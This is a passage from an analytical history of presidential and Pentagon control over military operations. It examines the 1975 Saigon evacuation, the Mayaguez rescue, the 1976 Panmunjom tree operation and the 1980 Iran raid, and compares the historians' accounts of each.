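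This fear is a good reason to keep bombers away from the Chinese border and the main port, but a much weaker reason to approve bridge targets in the southern part of the country week by week. Johnson could have drawn the forbidden zones and let his commanders choose targets everywhere else. Matthews recommends this sort of arrangement, in which politicians and officers agree on rules of engagement beforehand and the officers make their own decisions within them.

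Johnson's strategy made it hard to delegate the choice of targets, however. If he meant each raid as a signal to Hanoi, he had a reason to choose the raids himself, because a commander who picked the most militarily useful targets might send the wrong signal. The Chiefs' main disagreement was therefore with the strategy, and letting commanders choose the targets would not have resolved it. Matthews says that events proved the Chiefs right about the air defences. That is strong evidence against the gradual approach, but it does not show that heavier bombing would have made North Vietnam give up or that China would have tolerated it.

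### The last night in Saigon

By late April 1975, the North Vietnamese army was about to capture Saigon, and President Gerald Ford was already setting numerical targets for the American withdrawal. *Vietnam Evacuation* (1975), the White House record of a meeting on 29 April, shows that he told congressional leaders he had ordered the embassy to get down to 1,095 Americans the previous Saturday. By the time of the meeting, planes could no longer use the city's airport, and helicopters had to carry everyone else to American ships offshore.

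Most of the evacuees left from a military compound at the airport, where American officers had planned the operation. Helicopters took 4,870 people from there without serious trouble. The embassy had expected to evacuate only 100 to 300 people from its grounds, but thousands gathered there when they could not get through the streets to the airport.

The ambassador, Graham Martin, was partly responsible for the poor planning. He discouraged visible preparations because he feared they would start a panic and bring down what remained of South Vietnam's defences. He had also dismissed an Air Force general who sent the Pacific headquarters a frank report on the situation. Matthews concedes that Martin faced a dilemma but blames him for risking disaster.

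Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, ran the evacuation from the White House in Ford's name. His instructions specified how many helicopters could go, who could board them and when they had to stop. Martin, meanwhile, was bargaining for more aircraft. In his *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Vietnam* (1975), sent at about midnight, he thanked Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, for nineteen CH-46 helicopter flights but asked for the capacity of thirty flights by the larger CH-53. By his estimate, a CH-46 held about two-fifths as many people, so Washington had offered him roughly a quarter of the capacity he wanted.

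A few hours later the Pacific headquarters relayed a message from President Ford. He authorized the headquarters to send "19 helicopters and no more", based on a reported total of 726 evacuees, and expected Martin to be on the last one. An added note said the secretary of defense wanted the final flight to leave by 3:45 a.m.

The order specified the number of helicopters but not their type, which determined whether there would be enough seats for 726 people. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Last Men Out*, the Marines at the embassy loaded CH-46s with groups of 20 to 25, so nineteen CH-46s would have carried 380 to 475 people. By Martin's ratio, nineteen CH-53s could have carried at least 950.

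Major Jim Kean, the senior Marine at the embassy, learned of the limit at 2:15 a.m., when a pilot leaned out of his window and shouted that only nineteen more flights would follow his. Kean could see that this would not be enough. His count also differed from Washington's.

| Time | People waiting at the embassy | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of 29 April | 2,000 | The embassy's reports, which repeated this figure however many people had left |
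| About midnight | 1,100 | Matthews, drawing on an officer who helped run the evacuation |
| Early on 30 April | 726 | The total behind the presidential order |
| 2:15 a.m. | At least 850, plus about 200 Marines | Kean's estimate |
| About 5:00 a.m. | 420 | Matthews, for the refugees still there when Martin left |

At 3:30 a.m., according to Smithsonian magazine, the White House sent another message to Brigadier General Richard Carey, who was overseeing the evacuation from a command ship. Martin was to leave immediately, and no more Vietnamese were to be evacuated. Kean radioed Carey that some 400 refugees stood between his Marines and the embassy door and would be left behind if he pulled the Marines back. Carey answered that this was what "the president of the United States directs". Martin's helicopter took off at 4:58.

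Six more flights would have cleared the compound, and Matthews says there were helicopters and time for them. Captain Stuart Herrington, one of six officers and sergeants who had volunteered to organize the crowd, had been promising people that they would get out. The Foreign Service Journal (2015) reports that he had told them he would not leave before they did. Those left behind included the embassy's firefighters, who had volunteered to stay to the end, and more than a dozen members of the South Korean embassy. The last Marines left at 7:46. A North Vietnamese tank broke through the gates of the presidential palace a little after eleven.

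### Kissinger's explanation

In April 1995 Kissinger watched a television documentary about the fall of Saigon in which Herrington appeared. He arranged to meet Herrington and told him that he had never known about the 420 people. He said that if he had known the number was manageable, an order to get them out would almost certainly have followed.

Matthews believes him, with good reason. If the embassy reported 2,000 people waiting after every load, officials in Washington could easily conclude that the crowd would never shrink. The White House (1975) acknowledged in a paper for Ford that its evacuation figures were "merely estimated". Officials also suspected Martin of exaggerating his numbers to save more Vietnamese. Time's *The Exodus* quotes one official's joke that Martin "got all 600 of his 500 Vietnamese out". Faster communication did not correct these figures, just as it had not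 corrected the inflated body counts a few years earlier.

But Matthews thinks Kissinger's explanation misses the point. Kissinger knew that officers on the ground could see the compound for themselves. In Matthews's view, his mistake was making tactical decisions from 9,000 miles away at all, because anyone who does so will eventually act on bad information.

Matthews is right about the nineteen helicopters. Washington knew nothing that made it a better judge of the number of flights than Carey or Kean, so this was over-centralization. Ford could instead have set a deadline for getting the last American out and let Carey fill every flight until then. Kean would still have had to leave people behind if time ran out, but not because of a wrong count.

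The decision to end the airlift at some point is easier to defend. One pilot had made 32 round trips in fifteen hours, and helicopters were taking fire over the city. The people on the spot also disagreed. During the night an admiral had grounded the flights, citing safety and orders from Washington, and Carey had to argue with him to get them going again. In his *Telegram from Ambassador Martin Concerning the Evacuation of Saigon* (1975), Martin asked for a presidential order to finish the job quickly, and for helicopters to take out the remaining Americans and their children. The Navy wanted a presidential order too, according to The Foreign Service Journal, because nothing else would get Martin to leave. The president was the lowest official with authority over both the ambassador and the admiral. Matthews's rule of leaving matters to the professional at the scene is little help when several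 professionals there disagree.

### The link and the politics

Johnson's Tuesday lunches show how much a president can centralize military decisions without fast communications. His reasons were political. He feared a wider war, distrusted his generals and wanted to use bombing as a bargaining tool. These motives did not come from communications technology, and he would have acted on them even with worse radios.

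Kennedy had similar fears, but he could not wait for a weekly meeting while a ship approached the blockade line. Without a quick way to reach the fleet, he would have had to either trust Anderson's procedures or write stricter rules beforehand, perhaps forbidding any captain to fire without permission. The link let him put off the decision until he knew which ship was coming and what Khrushchev was doing. This helped because the most important facts, about Soviet intentions, were at least as likely to reach Washington as to reach a destroyer.

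The most important facts in Saigon were inside the embassy walls, where politics and bad planning, not radio, had put the crowd. The communications link let Washington ration helicopters during the night and gave the ration the force of a presidential order, which nobody above Kean was willing to disobey. It also carried misunderstandings in both directions. When Martin's pilot radioed the code phrase "The tiger is out of his cage", someone took it to mean that every American had left, and the fleet grounded its helicopters while Marines were still on the embassy roof. Kissinger learned of the mistake from a reporter's question.

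Even if the line to Washington had been cut, some people might not have escaped. Martin used the same link to ask for more aircraft, and Scowcroft replied that six CH-53s from the airport operation would be available at once. If no one could have appealed to the president, the admiral who had grounded the flights might have kept them grounded, leaving far more than 420 people in the compound. Ford and Kissinger had little time to consider this before Cambodian forces seized the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*, twelve days after Saigon fell, and they began directing another operation from Washington.

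## The Mayaguez rescue, 1975

On 12 May 1975 the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had taken power in Cambodia less than a month earlier, seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* in the Gulf of Thailand with about 40 men aboard. American forces had recovered the ship and the whole crew by the evening of 15 May, but 41 servicemen died in the operation. Most of the fighting took place on the island of Koh Tang, where none of the crew was present.

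Soldiers often cite the operation as a case of presidential micromanagement. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) quotes Ralph Wetterhahn, who wrote a book on the battle and called it "micromanaged from no less than the office of the President". Christopher Lamb, who defends civilian oversight, rejects the charge in *The Mayaguez Crisis, Mission Command, and Civil-Military Relations* (2018), which draws on declassified records. HistoryNet calls Lamb's book the definitive account. The evidence supports Lamb on the decisions that led to the most deaths, but two White House orders are hard to defend.

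### Four days on two clocks

Cambodia was eleven hours ahead of Washington, so advisers who met late in the evening were discussing events of the next morning.

| Cambodia | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 2:18 p.m. | 12 May, 3:18 a.m. | A company in Jakarta hears the ship's distress call |
| 12 May, about 11 p.m. | 12 May, about noon | First meeting of the National Security Council |
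| 13 May, 9:30 p.m. | 13 May, 10:30 a.m. | Second meeting |
| 14 May, morning | 13 May, late evening | Third meeting, while a fishing boat takes the crew to the mainland |
| 15 May, early hours | 14 May, afternoon | Fourth meeting, at which Ford approves the assault |
| 15 May, about 6 a.m. | 14 May, about 7 p.m. | The first Marines land on Koh Tang |
| 15 May, about 10 a.m. | 14 May, about 11 p.m. | The destroyer USS *Wilson* picks up the crew |
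| 15 May, about noon | 15 May, about 1 a.m. | The second wave of Marines lands |
| 15 May, around nightfall | 15 May, morning | The last helicopters leave the island |

The American embassy in Jakarta relayed the distress call to Hawaii and Washington within about two hours. Ford heard of it at his morning briefing and called a meeting of the National Security Council, the committee of the president and his chief advisers on foreign policy, defence and intelligence. In *The Mayaguez Incident*, Miller (2019) concludes from the minutes that Ford chose military action at the first meeting and that the council rarely went back to the alternatives.

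Ford's advisers kept bringing up the *Pueblo*, whose crew North Korea had held for eleven months, and wanted to act before the Khmer Rouge could take their prisoners to the mainland. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, mentioned that the Cambodians had already seized a Panamanian and a Philippine ship and let both go, but this did not slow the discussion. Miller thinks the comparison with a Navy spy ship led the council to set itself an unnecessary deadline, but Matthews calls Ford's wish to reach the crew quickly legitimate. Nobody in Washington knew why the Khmer Rouge had taken the ship, so it was reasonable to fear a long hostage crisis. Still, the two recent releases were a good reason to give diplomacy another day or two. The United States had no relations with the new Cambodian government and did little more than send it a message through China.

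On 13 May patrol planes found the ship at anchor off Koh Tang, about 30 miles from the mainland, and an aircrew saw what looked like crewmen going to the island. Marines and Air Force helicopters gathered at Utapao, a Thai air base 190 nautical miles away. A Pentagon paper for Ford leaned towards waiting until at least the morning of 16 May. By then the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* would be close enough for helicopters to take off from its deck.

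Schlesinger repeated this advice at the third meeting. Kissinger proposed attacking on the 15th instead, and William Colby, the director of the CIA, was among those who urged speed. Schlesinger objected that the carrier would not be there, then gave way. By the fourth meeting, General David Jones, the acting head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was also committed to the earlier date. At that meeting, Colby said the Cambodians had apparently put at least some of the crew ashore the night before at Kompong Som, a mainland port. The council kept its plan to assault Koh Tang.

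The commander of the assault force expected to meet 18 to 20 irregular soldiers and their families. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated 150 to 200 soldiers with mortars, machine guns and rocket launchers, which was nearly right, but its estimate never reached him. Eight helicopters were supposed to land the first Marines within ten minutes. The defenders shot down three and badly damaged the other five. Over three hours, only 131 of the 170 Marines got ashore, in separate groups too weak to be safe. Meanwhile, the warship USS *Holt* came alongside the *Mayaguez*, and a boarding party found it empty.

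The Cambodians had released the crew less than twenty minutes after the first landing. Hughes thinks they did so despite the assault on the island, and gives more credit to the air attacks on Cambodian boats and Kompong Som. The public treated the operation as a victory, and Ford's popularity rose for a while.

Published counts of the dead differ mainly in what they include. Hughes lists 15 killed, 3 missing and 49 wounded in the attack on Koh Tang, a total of 67, though he gives 68 elsewhere. He separately counts the 23 men who died on 13 May when a helicopter crashed during the preparations. Adding them to the killed and missing gives the usual total of 41. Figures released at the time were less reliable, because each service reported to Washington through its own channel and the defense secretary's office gave out unverified numbers.

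The three missing men were Marines. Their comrades thought they had left on another helicopter until a headcount after the evacuation showed otherwise. Khmer Rouge soldiers probably captured and executed them.

### Who could speak to whom

The best guide to the chain of command is CINCPAC's *The SS Mayaguez Incident* (1976), the official history by the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. Admiral Noel Gayler commanded that headquarters, and Air Force Lieutenant General John Burns, in Thailand, was the senior officer in the region.

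| Who | Where | Authority | Voice links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and his council | White House | Could give orders to everyone below | The Pentagon |
| Schlesinger and Jones | The Pentagon | Passed the president's orders to Hawaii | The White House, Gayler and Burns |
| Gayler | Hawaii | Commanded all Pacific forces in the operation | The Pentagon and Burns |
| Burns | Thailand | Commanded the Marines and Air Force units, and could ask the Navy for support | The Pentagon, Gayler and the airborne command post |
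| Airborne command post | An aircraft near the island | Coordinated the fight for Burns | Burns, the ships and the other aircraft |
| The Marines | Koh Tang | Ran the fight on the ground | Aircraft overhead, on the radios they had left |

The Pentagon, Hawaii and Thailand were linked by a voice conference that stayed open. Ford could use it to find out what a pilot was seeing and send back a decision while the pilot was still circling, but messages in both directions passed through several people.

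The conference also blurred the chain of command. In his first instructions, Burns wrote that he would keep complete control of the operation, acting on direction from the Pentagon's command centre, which left out his own superior, Gayler. Gayler's next message corrected him, stating that Hawaii held command under the Joint Chiefs. CINCPAC gives Burns's mistake as an example of what could go wrong when officials in Washington could control distant events directly. The mistake was easy to make, since a general in direct contact with the Pentagon could well wonder why he needed to go through Hawaii.

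Anyone senior on the conference could also ask for information at any moment. CINCPAC complained that the lack of set procedures encouraged ad hoc questions from superiors, and that what people said over the voice link did not always match the written reports. Staff had to sort out the discrepancies during the operation.

Communications were worst on the island. The Marines lost some of their radio equipment in one of the helicopter crashes, and one Marine directed air strikes while swimming offshore after the defenders shot down his helicopter. Enemy forces could have listened to some of the tactical traffic as easily as the Americans did. The technology that worked best connected the three headquarters furthest from the fighting and did little to help the people fighting talk to each other.

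Uniformed officers in Washington gave detailed instructions too. On the first day the Pentagon's command centre told Gayler which part of the gulf to patrol, how close to the mainland his planes could go and which places to photograph. Gayler passed the patrol order to the fleet, which passed it to the air patrol group in the Philippines that had the planes. Nobody complained, perhaps because each level of command knew what the one below it was doing.

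### The boat with the crew aboard

After the second council meeting, Ford directed the military to intercept boats approaching or leaving Koh Tang. Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, relayed an order "to sink anything coming off Koh Tang", according to Matthews, who relies on *A Very Short War* (1995) by John Guilmartin, a retired Air Force officer and historian. At dawn on 14 May, a fishing boat carrying the crew of the *Mayaguez* left the island for the mainland.

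Accounts differ on who saved them. Matthews credits Schlesinger, who stalled instead of carrying out the order. Hughes credits the pilots, who saw "Caucasian faces" on the boat and held their fire. They tried to turn it back with warning shots and tear gas, but it kept going. When their report reached the council during its third meeting, Ford changed his mind and let the boat proceed. The two accounts are compatible, since the pilots hesitated and Schlesinger did not insist on the order.

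The original order was micromanagement, since a commander at the scene would normally decide which boats to attack within general rules. It was also a bad way to achieve Ford's goal, which was to stop the Cambodians from moving their prisoners. A boat leaving the island could thwart that goal only if it carried prisoners, and sinking it would then kill the men he was trying to rescue.

The order makes sense only if the White House preferred dead crewmen to hostages. *Newsweek* reported soon afterwards that Kissinger had told the council that the crew's lives "must unfortunately be a secondary consideration". Kissinger denied it, and the minutes of the meeting contain no such remark. Miller nevertheless concludes from the minutes as a whole that the council treated the crew as a means to an end. Ford's decision about the fishing boat counts against this, because when he had to choose, he let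 the Cambodians take the crew to the mainland, the outcome he had most wanted to prevent.

The fast link was useful here because it carried what a pilot had seen to Ford while he could still withdraw his order. Without it, the pilots would have had to sink the boat or disobey on their own authority. But the call to Washington would have been unnecessary if Ford had told commanders to stop the Cambodians from moving the crew and to avoid endangering the crew themselves. A pilot who saw white faces on deck would then have known what to do.

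The council's response to the news is harder to excuse. Its members had just heard that a boat with Caucasians aboard was heading for Kompong Som, yet they went on discussing how soon to attack Koh Tang. Hughes quotes David Mets, who flew a transport aircraft in the operation and believed from another pilot's report that the crew was not on the island. Mets said that this "was not so clear back in Washington". The report about the boat had reached the White House from the gulf in time to save the crew, but the council still did not ask whether the assault had lost its purpose.

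### The order to disengage

News that the *Wilson* had the crew reached the White House at about eleven in the evening. Ford was jubilant and ordered his forces to stop offensive operations and disengage from Koh Tang at once. This was sensible from his point of view, because he had sent the Marines to recover a ship and its crew, both were safe, and every further hour on the island risked lives for nothing.

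The order came at a terrible time for the Marines, who were fighting at close range near the beach. The enemy could fire on the landing zones, and the second wave had not arrived. In a helicopter withdrawal under fire, each departing load leaves fewer men to hold back the enemy while the next helicopter lands, and the last group has almost no protection. The surest way to get everyone off Koh Tang was therefore to land more Marines first, which would have looked perverse to anyone in Washington who was trying to end the fight.

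Officers at the scene protested immediately. Someone higher up, whom Matthews calls "a courageous soul", countermanded the order and let the second wave continue. About 100 more Marines landed around noon. Miller writes that Ford cancelled the third wave, which is probably the part of his order that remained in effect. The withdrawal took more than five hours, with support from aircraft, naval guns and a machine gun on the *Wilson*'s small boat.

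Only Ford could decide that the operation had achieved its purpose. But the right moment to break contact depended on the enemy's fire, the number of working helicopters and the remaining daylight, and he knew less about all of these than Burns or the Marines did. Ford set the moment himself, repeating the mistake he had made with the nineteen helicopters in Saigon two weeks earlier. He could have told Burns to get the Marines off with as few losses as possible and let Burns decide when.

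Ford may not have meant to stop reinforcements. He may have ordered an end to offensive operations without knowing that a second wave was in the air, in which case his advisers were at fault for not telling him. Either way, the order nearly stranded the first wave. Unlike at the embassy in Saigon, the protests reached someone with the courage to act on them, but Matthews is right that an army cannot rely on its officers to defy bad presidential orders.

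### Too much control or too little conversation

Miller accuses the council of micromanaging the operation without telling the planners what the council cared about most. Kissinger told the first meeting that there were two problems, getting the ship back and how the United States would look, and that solving one might not solve the other. At a later meeting Robert Hartmann, one of Ford's counsellors, said more bluntly, "What you decide is not as important as what the public perceives." Lamb also thinks the council wanted to look tough, though he gives little weight to Ford's popularity at home and more to the country's reputation abroad.

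The planners assumed that the crew's safety came first. The assault troops expected aircraft to bombard the island's defences before the landing, but the planners cancelled the bombardment late because it might kill the crew. Miller argues that if the council had told the planners its real priority, the bombardment would have gone ahead and the Marines would have met less resistance.

His general point about commander's intent is sound, but the example is less convincing. Killing forty American sailors with American bombs would have ruined the reputation the council wanted to protect, so planners who knew about that priority might have made the same choice. They needed to know that the crew had probably left the island more than they needed to know the council's priorities. With that information, they could have bombarded the island with less fear of killing the crew, or questioned the need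 for a landing.

The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, reports Lamb's view that officers who questioned their commander's intent would quickly have exposed the false assumptions behind the operation, but such exchanges were largely absent. This view nearly reverses the usual accusation of micromanagement, because it implies that Washington and the field had too little serious discussion, even though a voice line between them was open.

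Much of the evidence fits Lamb's account. The council decided to use force and chose the date, both decisions that a president can properly make. Burns's headquarters planned the assault, and its planners gave up the bombardment. Schlesinger and Jones knew the case for waiting until the 16th and stopped arguing for it. No civilian stopped anyone from sending the accurate estimate of enemy strength to the assault commander. Miller reports that most scholars blame how intelligence was shared more than how it was collected, and think the confused command structure made the sharing worse.

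The council was also badly informed. Ford asked Colby whether to expect about 100 defenders, and Colby agreed, adding that the Khmer Rouge had probably not had time to send more. In fact, they had reinforced the island after Saigon fell because they feared the Vietnamese. On 14 May the American embassy in Tehran cabled that Chinese diplomats there expected an early release of the ship. Early the next day, as the operation was getting under way, Cambodian radio announced that the government would release it. Hughes found no sign that the council discussed either report. He adds that Lamb believes Kissinger, who pushed hardest for force, knew about the cable and kept it from his colleagues.

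The deaths also fit Lamb's explanation better than Wetterhahn's. A helicopter crash killed 23 of the 41 before the assault began. The other 18 were attacking a far stronger enemy than they expected, without a bombardment. Neither of the White House's two tactical orders clearly caused a death, because the pilots and Schlesinger held back on the first and someone reversed the second. The three Marines left behind are a possible exception. A commander free to choose might have held the beach overnight and withdrawn in daylight with less confusion, although staying another night could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

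The decision to attack a day early probably did more harm than either order. The Marines lost a day of planning, the use of the carrier's deck and some of their air support. But the decision was not micromanagement, because only the president had the authority to weigh the danger to the troops against the danger of a hostage crisis. Ford decided badly, largely because his advisers had understated the risk to the troops.

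The accusation of micromanagement is therefore fair for the orders to sink boats and to disengage, but micromanagement does not explain why the assault went so wrong. Both orders show that Ford and his staff were willing to settle tactical details from Washington, and luck limited the damage as much as judgement did.

### Two stories about radios

Officers who retell the *Mayaguez* story often exaggerate how direct the interference was. Singer repeats a claim that the on-scene commander eventually turned off his radios to escape his superiors' advice, but doesn't cite a source or name the commander.

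CINCPAC uses "on-scene commander" for Burns, who was at a headquarters in Thailand. If he had dropped out of the voice conference, Gayler and the Pentagon would have noticed at once, and someone would probably have held it against him. The other candidate is the Marine commander on Koh Tang, whose men depended on aircraft to keep the enemy off them. They had already lost some of their radio equipment, so turning off the rest would have been close to suicidal. The story may have begun with the radios lost in the crash, but this is a guess. No witness has been found, so the story is not yet evidence of anything.

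The better-known story comes from Major General John Singlaub's memoir, *Hazardous Duty*. He wrote that pilots circling the island were startled to hear Kissinger's accent in their earphones. By his account, the White House broke in on the command channel just as Burns was about to tell the helicopters not to land. Burns could not get through, and the Marines landed and suffered heavy casualties.

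Matthews says flatly that this never happened and that the account has other errors. The intelligence reports also make it implausible. According to Hughes, the commanders on the scene were still relying on the estimate of about 20 defenders without heavy weapons, so Burns had no obvious reason to call off the landing. The legend may come partly from the fishing boat incident, when a pilot's report did reach a room where Kissinger was sitting.

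Singlaub had reason to find the story believable. In August 1976, he was chief of staff to the American general in Korea, who had ordered him to make sure nobody in Washington could talk directly to the troops.

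## Korea in 1976 and Iran in 1980

In 1976 General Richard Stilwell, who commanded the American and United Nations forces in South Korea, wanted to protect troops on a mission to cut down a tree from interference by Washington. They succeeded without losing a man. In 1980 a raid to free American hostages in Iran, with satellite links to the Pentagon, ended with eight men dead in the desert. The two operations are weaker evidence for keeping Washington at a distance than their outcomes suggest, because Washington examined the Korean plan in detail beforehand and gave few orders on the night of the Iranian raid.

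### The tree at Panmunjom

The Joint Security Area was a circle 800 metres across inside the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and both sides had guards there. A poplar blocked the view between two United Nations checkpoints in the area, and on 18 August 1976 a small party went to prune it. North Korean soldiers told them to stop, then attacked with axes and clubs and killed two American officers, Captain Arthur Bonifas and Lieutenant Mark Barrett.

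Stilwell proposed to go back in force and cut the tree down, in an operation named after Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. ROK Drop's *DMZ Flashpoints* (2005), which reprints long passages of Singlaub's memoir, describes the plan. Two eight-man teams of engineers would do the cutting, and sixty American and South Korean guards would protect them with pistols and pickaxe handles. The whole ground force came to 813 men. Artillery, fighters, B-52 bombers and infantry in helicopters would wait nearby, many of them where the North Koreans could see them or pick them up on radar.

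Officials in Washington went over all this closely. Declassified papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Korea* folder include a list of eighteen issues for the White House crisis group, among them whether the B-52s should carry bombs and whether to warn the North Koreans first. The Joint Chiefs advised Stilwell not to send a letter he had proposed to the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung. They also opposed shelling a North Korean barracks while the engineers worked, because the men at the tree would be exposed to return fire. They preferred Stilwell's plan, which kept the artillery in reserve.

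Kissinger had wanted to hit the barracks. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* (1976), he complained four days after the operation that he had favoured firm action but lost the argument at Vail, the Colorado resort where Ford was staying. He said that having the president in Vail and himself on an airplane was "not the best arrangement for conducting military operations".

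### Keeping Washington off the line

According to Singlaub, whose account Matthews retells, Stilwell feared that the White House would start giving and cancelling orders to units in the field. Stilwell arranged for the secure line from the Pentagon to end in his own war room. Singlaub told the communications officer, Colonel James Young, that no higher headquarters was to bypass that room. If anyone asked for a direct connection, Young was to say that the two systems were incompatible.

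At about four in the morning, while Stilwell was on the telephone to the task force commander, the American ambassador tried to take the receiver out of his hand. Stilwell held on and offered to relay any questions the president had. Then, in Singlaub's telling, Washington began to call:

1. The Pentagon asked for a direct line to the task force commander.
2. Someone in Washington wanted to ask him how old the tree was.
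3. Twenty-five minutes later, the lieutenant general in charge of the military's worldwide communications personally demanded a connection.
4. Within another quarter of an hour, the civilian engineer who had designed the secure voice system called to explain how to link the supposedly incompatible equipment.

Young stalled them all. The engineers felled the tree in 42 minutes, and the force withdrew.

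Singlaub is a weak witness, since his story about Kissinger's voice over Koh Tang was false. Young told Matthews that the memoir exaggerated his part. He confirmed the order and said it had come from Stilwell himself, but he denied taking any of the four calls. He said someone else in the room might have taken them, perhaps Burns, who had directed the *Mayaguez* operation from Thailand and was now Stilwell's deputy. Young knew of one request from the White House, which his own deputy took. The deputy said he could not connect the caller to the task force but offered to pass on questions, and the caller did not object.

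The question about the tree's age may not have come from Washington either. *The Myth of Omniscient Cybernetics* (Giboney, 1983) attributes it to Stilwell's own headquarters in Seoul. When the task force replied that it didn't know, somebody at the headquarters told the men to count the rings. If so, the headquarters that was supposed to be preventing micromanagement was responsible for the silliest example of it in this incident.

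Stilwell did not cut Washington off completely. Technicians had a separate, unprotected line to the site. He ordered them to disconnect it, but they did so only after the tree was down, so people in the Pentagon's command centre heard the chainsaw.

*The August 1976 Incident Revisited* (Hayes, 2018) gives a more alarming version, taken from a paper by Conrad DeLateur, a former Marine colonel. In DeLateur's account, Stilwell took over the only two secure telephone lines into South Korea and put Styrofoam cups over the mouthpieces, so that the White House could hear his command post but could not talk to it. Hayes thinks this was extremely dangerous. The commander in the field had authority to shell the North Korean barracks if the North Koreans interfered, and the Army had moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. Some South Korean special forces departed from the plan and smashed up North Korean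 guard posts, and the North Koreans nearly brought down a helicopter with an American commander aboard.

In the version where Washington could reach Stilwell but not the task force, Ford could still have called off the operation by telling Stilwell to stop. In the version with cups over the mouthpieces, he might have heard a war begin without being able to stop it. The polite exchange that Young described fits the first version better, though it took place on a different line. Even Hayes accepts that Stilwell expected to have time to consult Washington before a local fight could spread.

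Nobody knows what Washington would have ordered, so it is hard to say how much the stalling helped. It is easier to give Stilwell credit for his restraint towards his own subordinates. By Giboney's account, he excused the task force from reporting to its corps headquarters. When the officer in charge at the tree moved a platoon without asking, Stilwell heard about it at once and said nothing. But the North Koreans did not try to stop the cutting, so the operation did not test anyone's command severely.

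Matthews admires Stilwell's nerve but thinks such tricks damage discipline and eventually hurt the officers who use them. General Heinz Guderian had used a similar trick in France in 1940, when he talked to his staff by wire instead of radio so that his superiors could not overhear that he was still advancing. Matthews would rather have everyone agree beforehand that the White House's line goes no further than the theatre commander. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, arranged this before the 1991 Gulf War, apparently with few problems.

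### Rumsfeld and the launch

Stilwell had some reason to be suspicious. On 20 June 1976, two months before the killings at Panmunjom, the Navy sent a launch into Beirut to evacuate Americans from the fighting. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, citing officers who had been in the Pentagon's command centre, wrote that Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, steered the launch himself by microphone. A major who had served in Lebanon and knew the harbour blurted out, "You can't do that!", because Rumsfeld's course was dangerous at low tide. Rumsfeld called him forward and relayed the major's directions to the bosun, the sailor in charge of the boat.

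Colonel Vincent Dambrauskas, who ran communications at the command centre, told Matthews and the readers of *ARMY Magazine* a different story. He did have instructions to set up a secure voice link to the bosun, but it reached only the fleet's flagship. Rumsfeld's deputy, William Clements, used it to exchange pleasantries with the admiral and talk about the weather.

Dambrauskas is the better witness, since he would have had to make the connection. But in his denial he confirms that someone in the Pentagon wanted to be able to talk to the man steering a small boat in Beirut harbour.

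### Desert One

Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. They still held 53 hostages the following April, when President Jimmy Carter ordered a rescue. On the evening of 24 April, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, a landing site in the desert southeast of Tehran, where they would meet C-130 transport planes and refuel before going on.

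Carter waited in the Oval Office while General Jones followed the raid from the Pentagon's command centre and reported to him by telephone. Jones, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had been their acting head during the *Mayaguez* crisis. Satellites let the rescue force contact the Pentagon almost instantly. The commander of the whole task force had to follow events at Desert One from far away.

Six of the eight helicopters arrived, the minimum the mission needed, but a hydraulic fault in one left five. The on-scene commander reported that he intended to abort, and Carter approved. While the force was refuelling to leave, a helicopter pilot, blinded by dust and flying without lights, hit a C-130, killing eight men. The survivors left the remaining helicopters behind. The hostages spent a total of 444 days in captivity.

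Carter had said he would not interfere in the tactical operation, and the decision to abort came from the force in the desert. Giboney still partly blames him, because of the conditions he set beforehand. Carter wanted the hostages out safely and as few Iranians hurt as possible. The force had to be able to withdraw by its own means at every stage, and somebody had to decide each time whether to go on. Giboney thinks so many decision points gave the force "an abort mentality".

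This is possible, but the number of working helicopters is enough to explain the abort. Nothing suggests that a commander with no link to Washington would have continued with five. A president also has good reason to want to be able to call off a raid on a foreign capital. The conditions probably made the plan more complicated, and so more likely to fail, but the men died in an accident that nobody in Washington had any part in.

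The officers who investigated the raid for the Joint Chiefs, chaired by Admiral James Holloway, mostly blamed the military. Holloway had persuaded the White House to accept Stilwell's plan in 1976. In the passage Matthews quotes, the officers called the command arrangements from the president down to the task force commander "ideal", but criticised the planning, coordination and training. Their finding is more credible because senior officers had no obvious motive to clear Carter at their own profession's expense.

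The problems with the chain of command began below the task force commander. A month before the raid, he got a deputy who outranked him. He named an on-site commander for Desert One only a week before the raid, and that officer was to hand over to the ground force leader after refuelling. In the dark, with engines running and dust blowing, men ended up shouting at each other. As on Koh Tang, reaching Washington was easier than coordinating the people at the scene.

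Secrecy made all this worse. To keep the raid from leaking, the planners improvised an organization instead of using the Joint Chiefs' existing counterterrorism plan, and no independent group reviewed the result. Units took instructions from several sources. The whole force rehearsed together only six times. The 56 soldiers who raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam in 1970 had rehearsed more than 150 times and carried 92 radios.

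### Giboney's five crises

Thomas Giboney, then an Army captain at the Command and General Staff College, compared five operations, chosen because American forces had intervened quickly and expected to come under fire. They were Son Tay, the *Mayaguez*, Paul Bunyan, Iran and the Congo in 1964, where American aircraft dropped Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from rebels.

He asked the same five yes-or-no questions about each:

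- Did everyone understand the chain of command?
- Could the field commander control all the forces at the scene?
- Was the field commander an essential member of the planning process?
- Did the rest of the plan follow from his plan for the fight on the ground?
- Did his superiors refrain from contacting him or his troops directly during the operation?

The table combines the two questions about command and the two about planning, as Giboney does.

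| Operation | Command clear and effective | Field commander central to planning | Superiors stayed off the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Son Tay, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | No | No | No | Draw |
| Paul Bunyan, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Iran, 1980 | No | Probably not | No | Failure |

Giboney concludes that the more higher levels of command involved themselves in tactical planning and execution, the lower the chance of success. The fit is perfect, but there are only five cases. Three of the operations were well run and three succeeded, and these would be the same three by chance one time in ten. The table's three columns also vary together, so it cannot show whether direct calls from Washington do any harm when the chain of command is clear.

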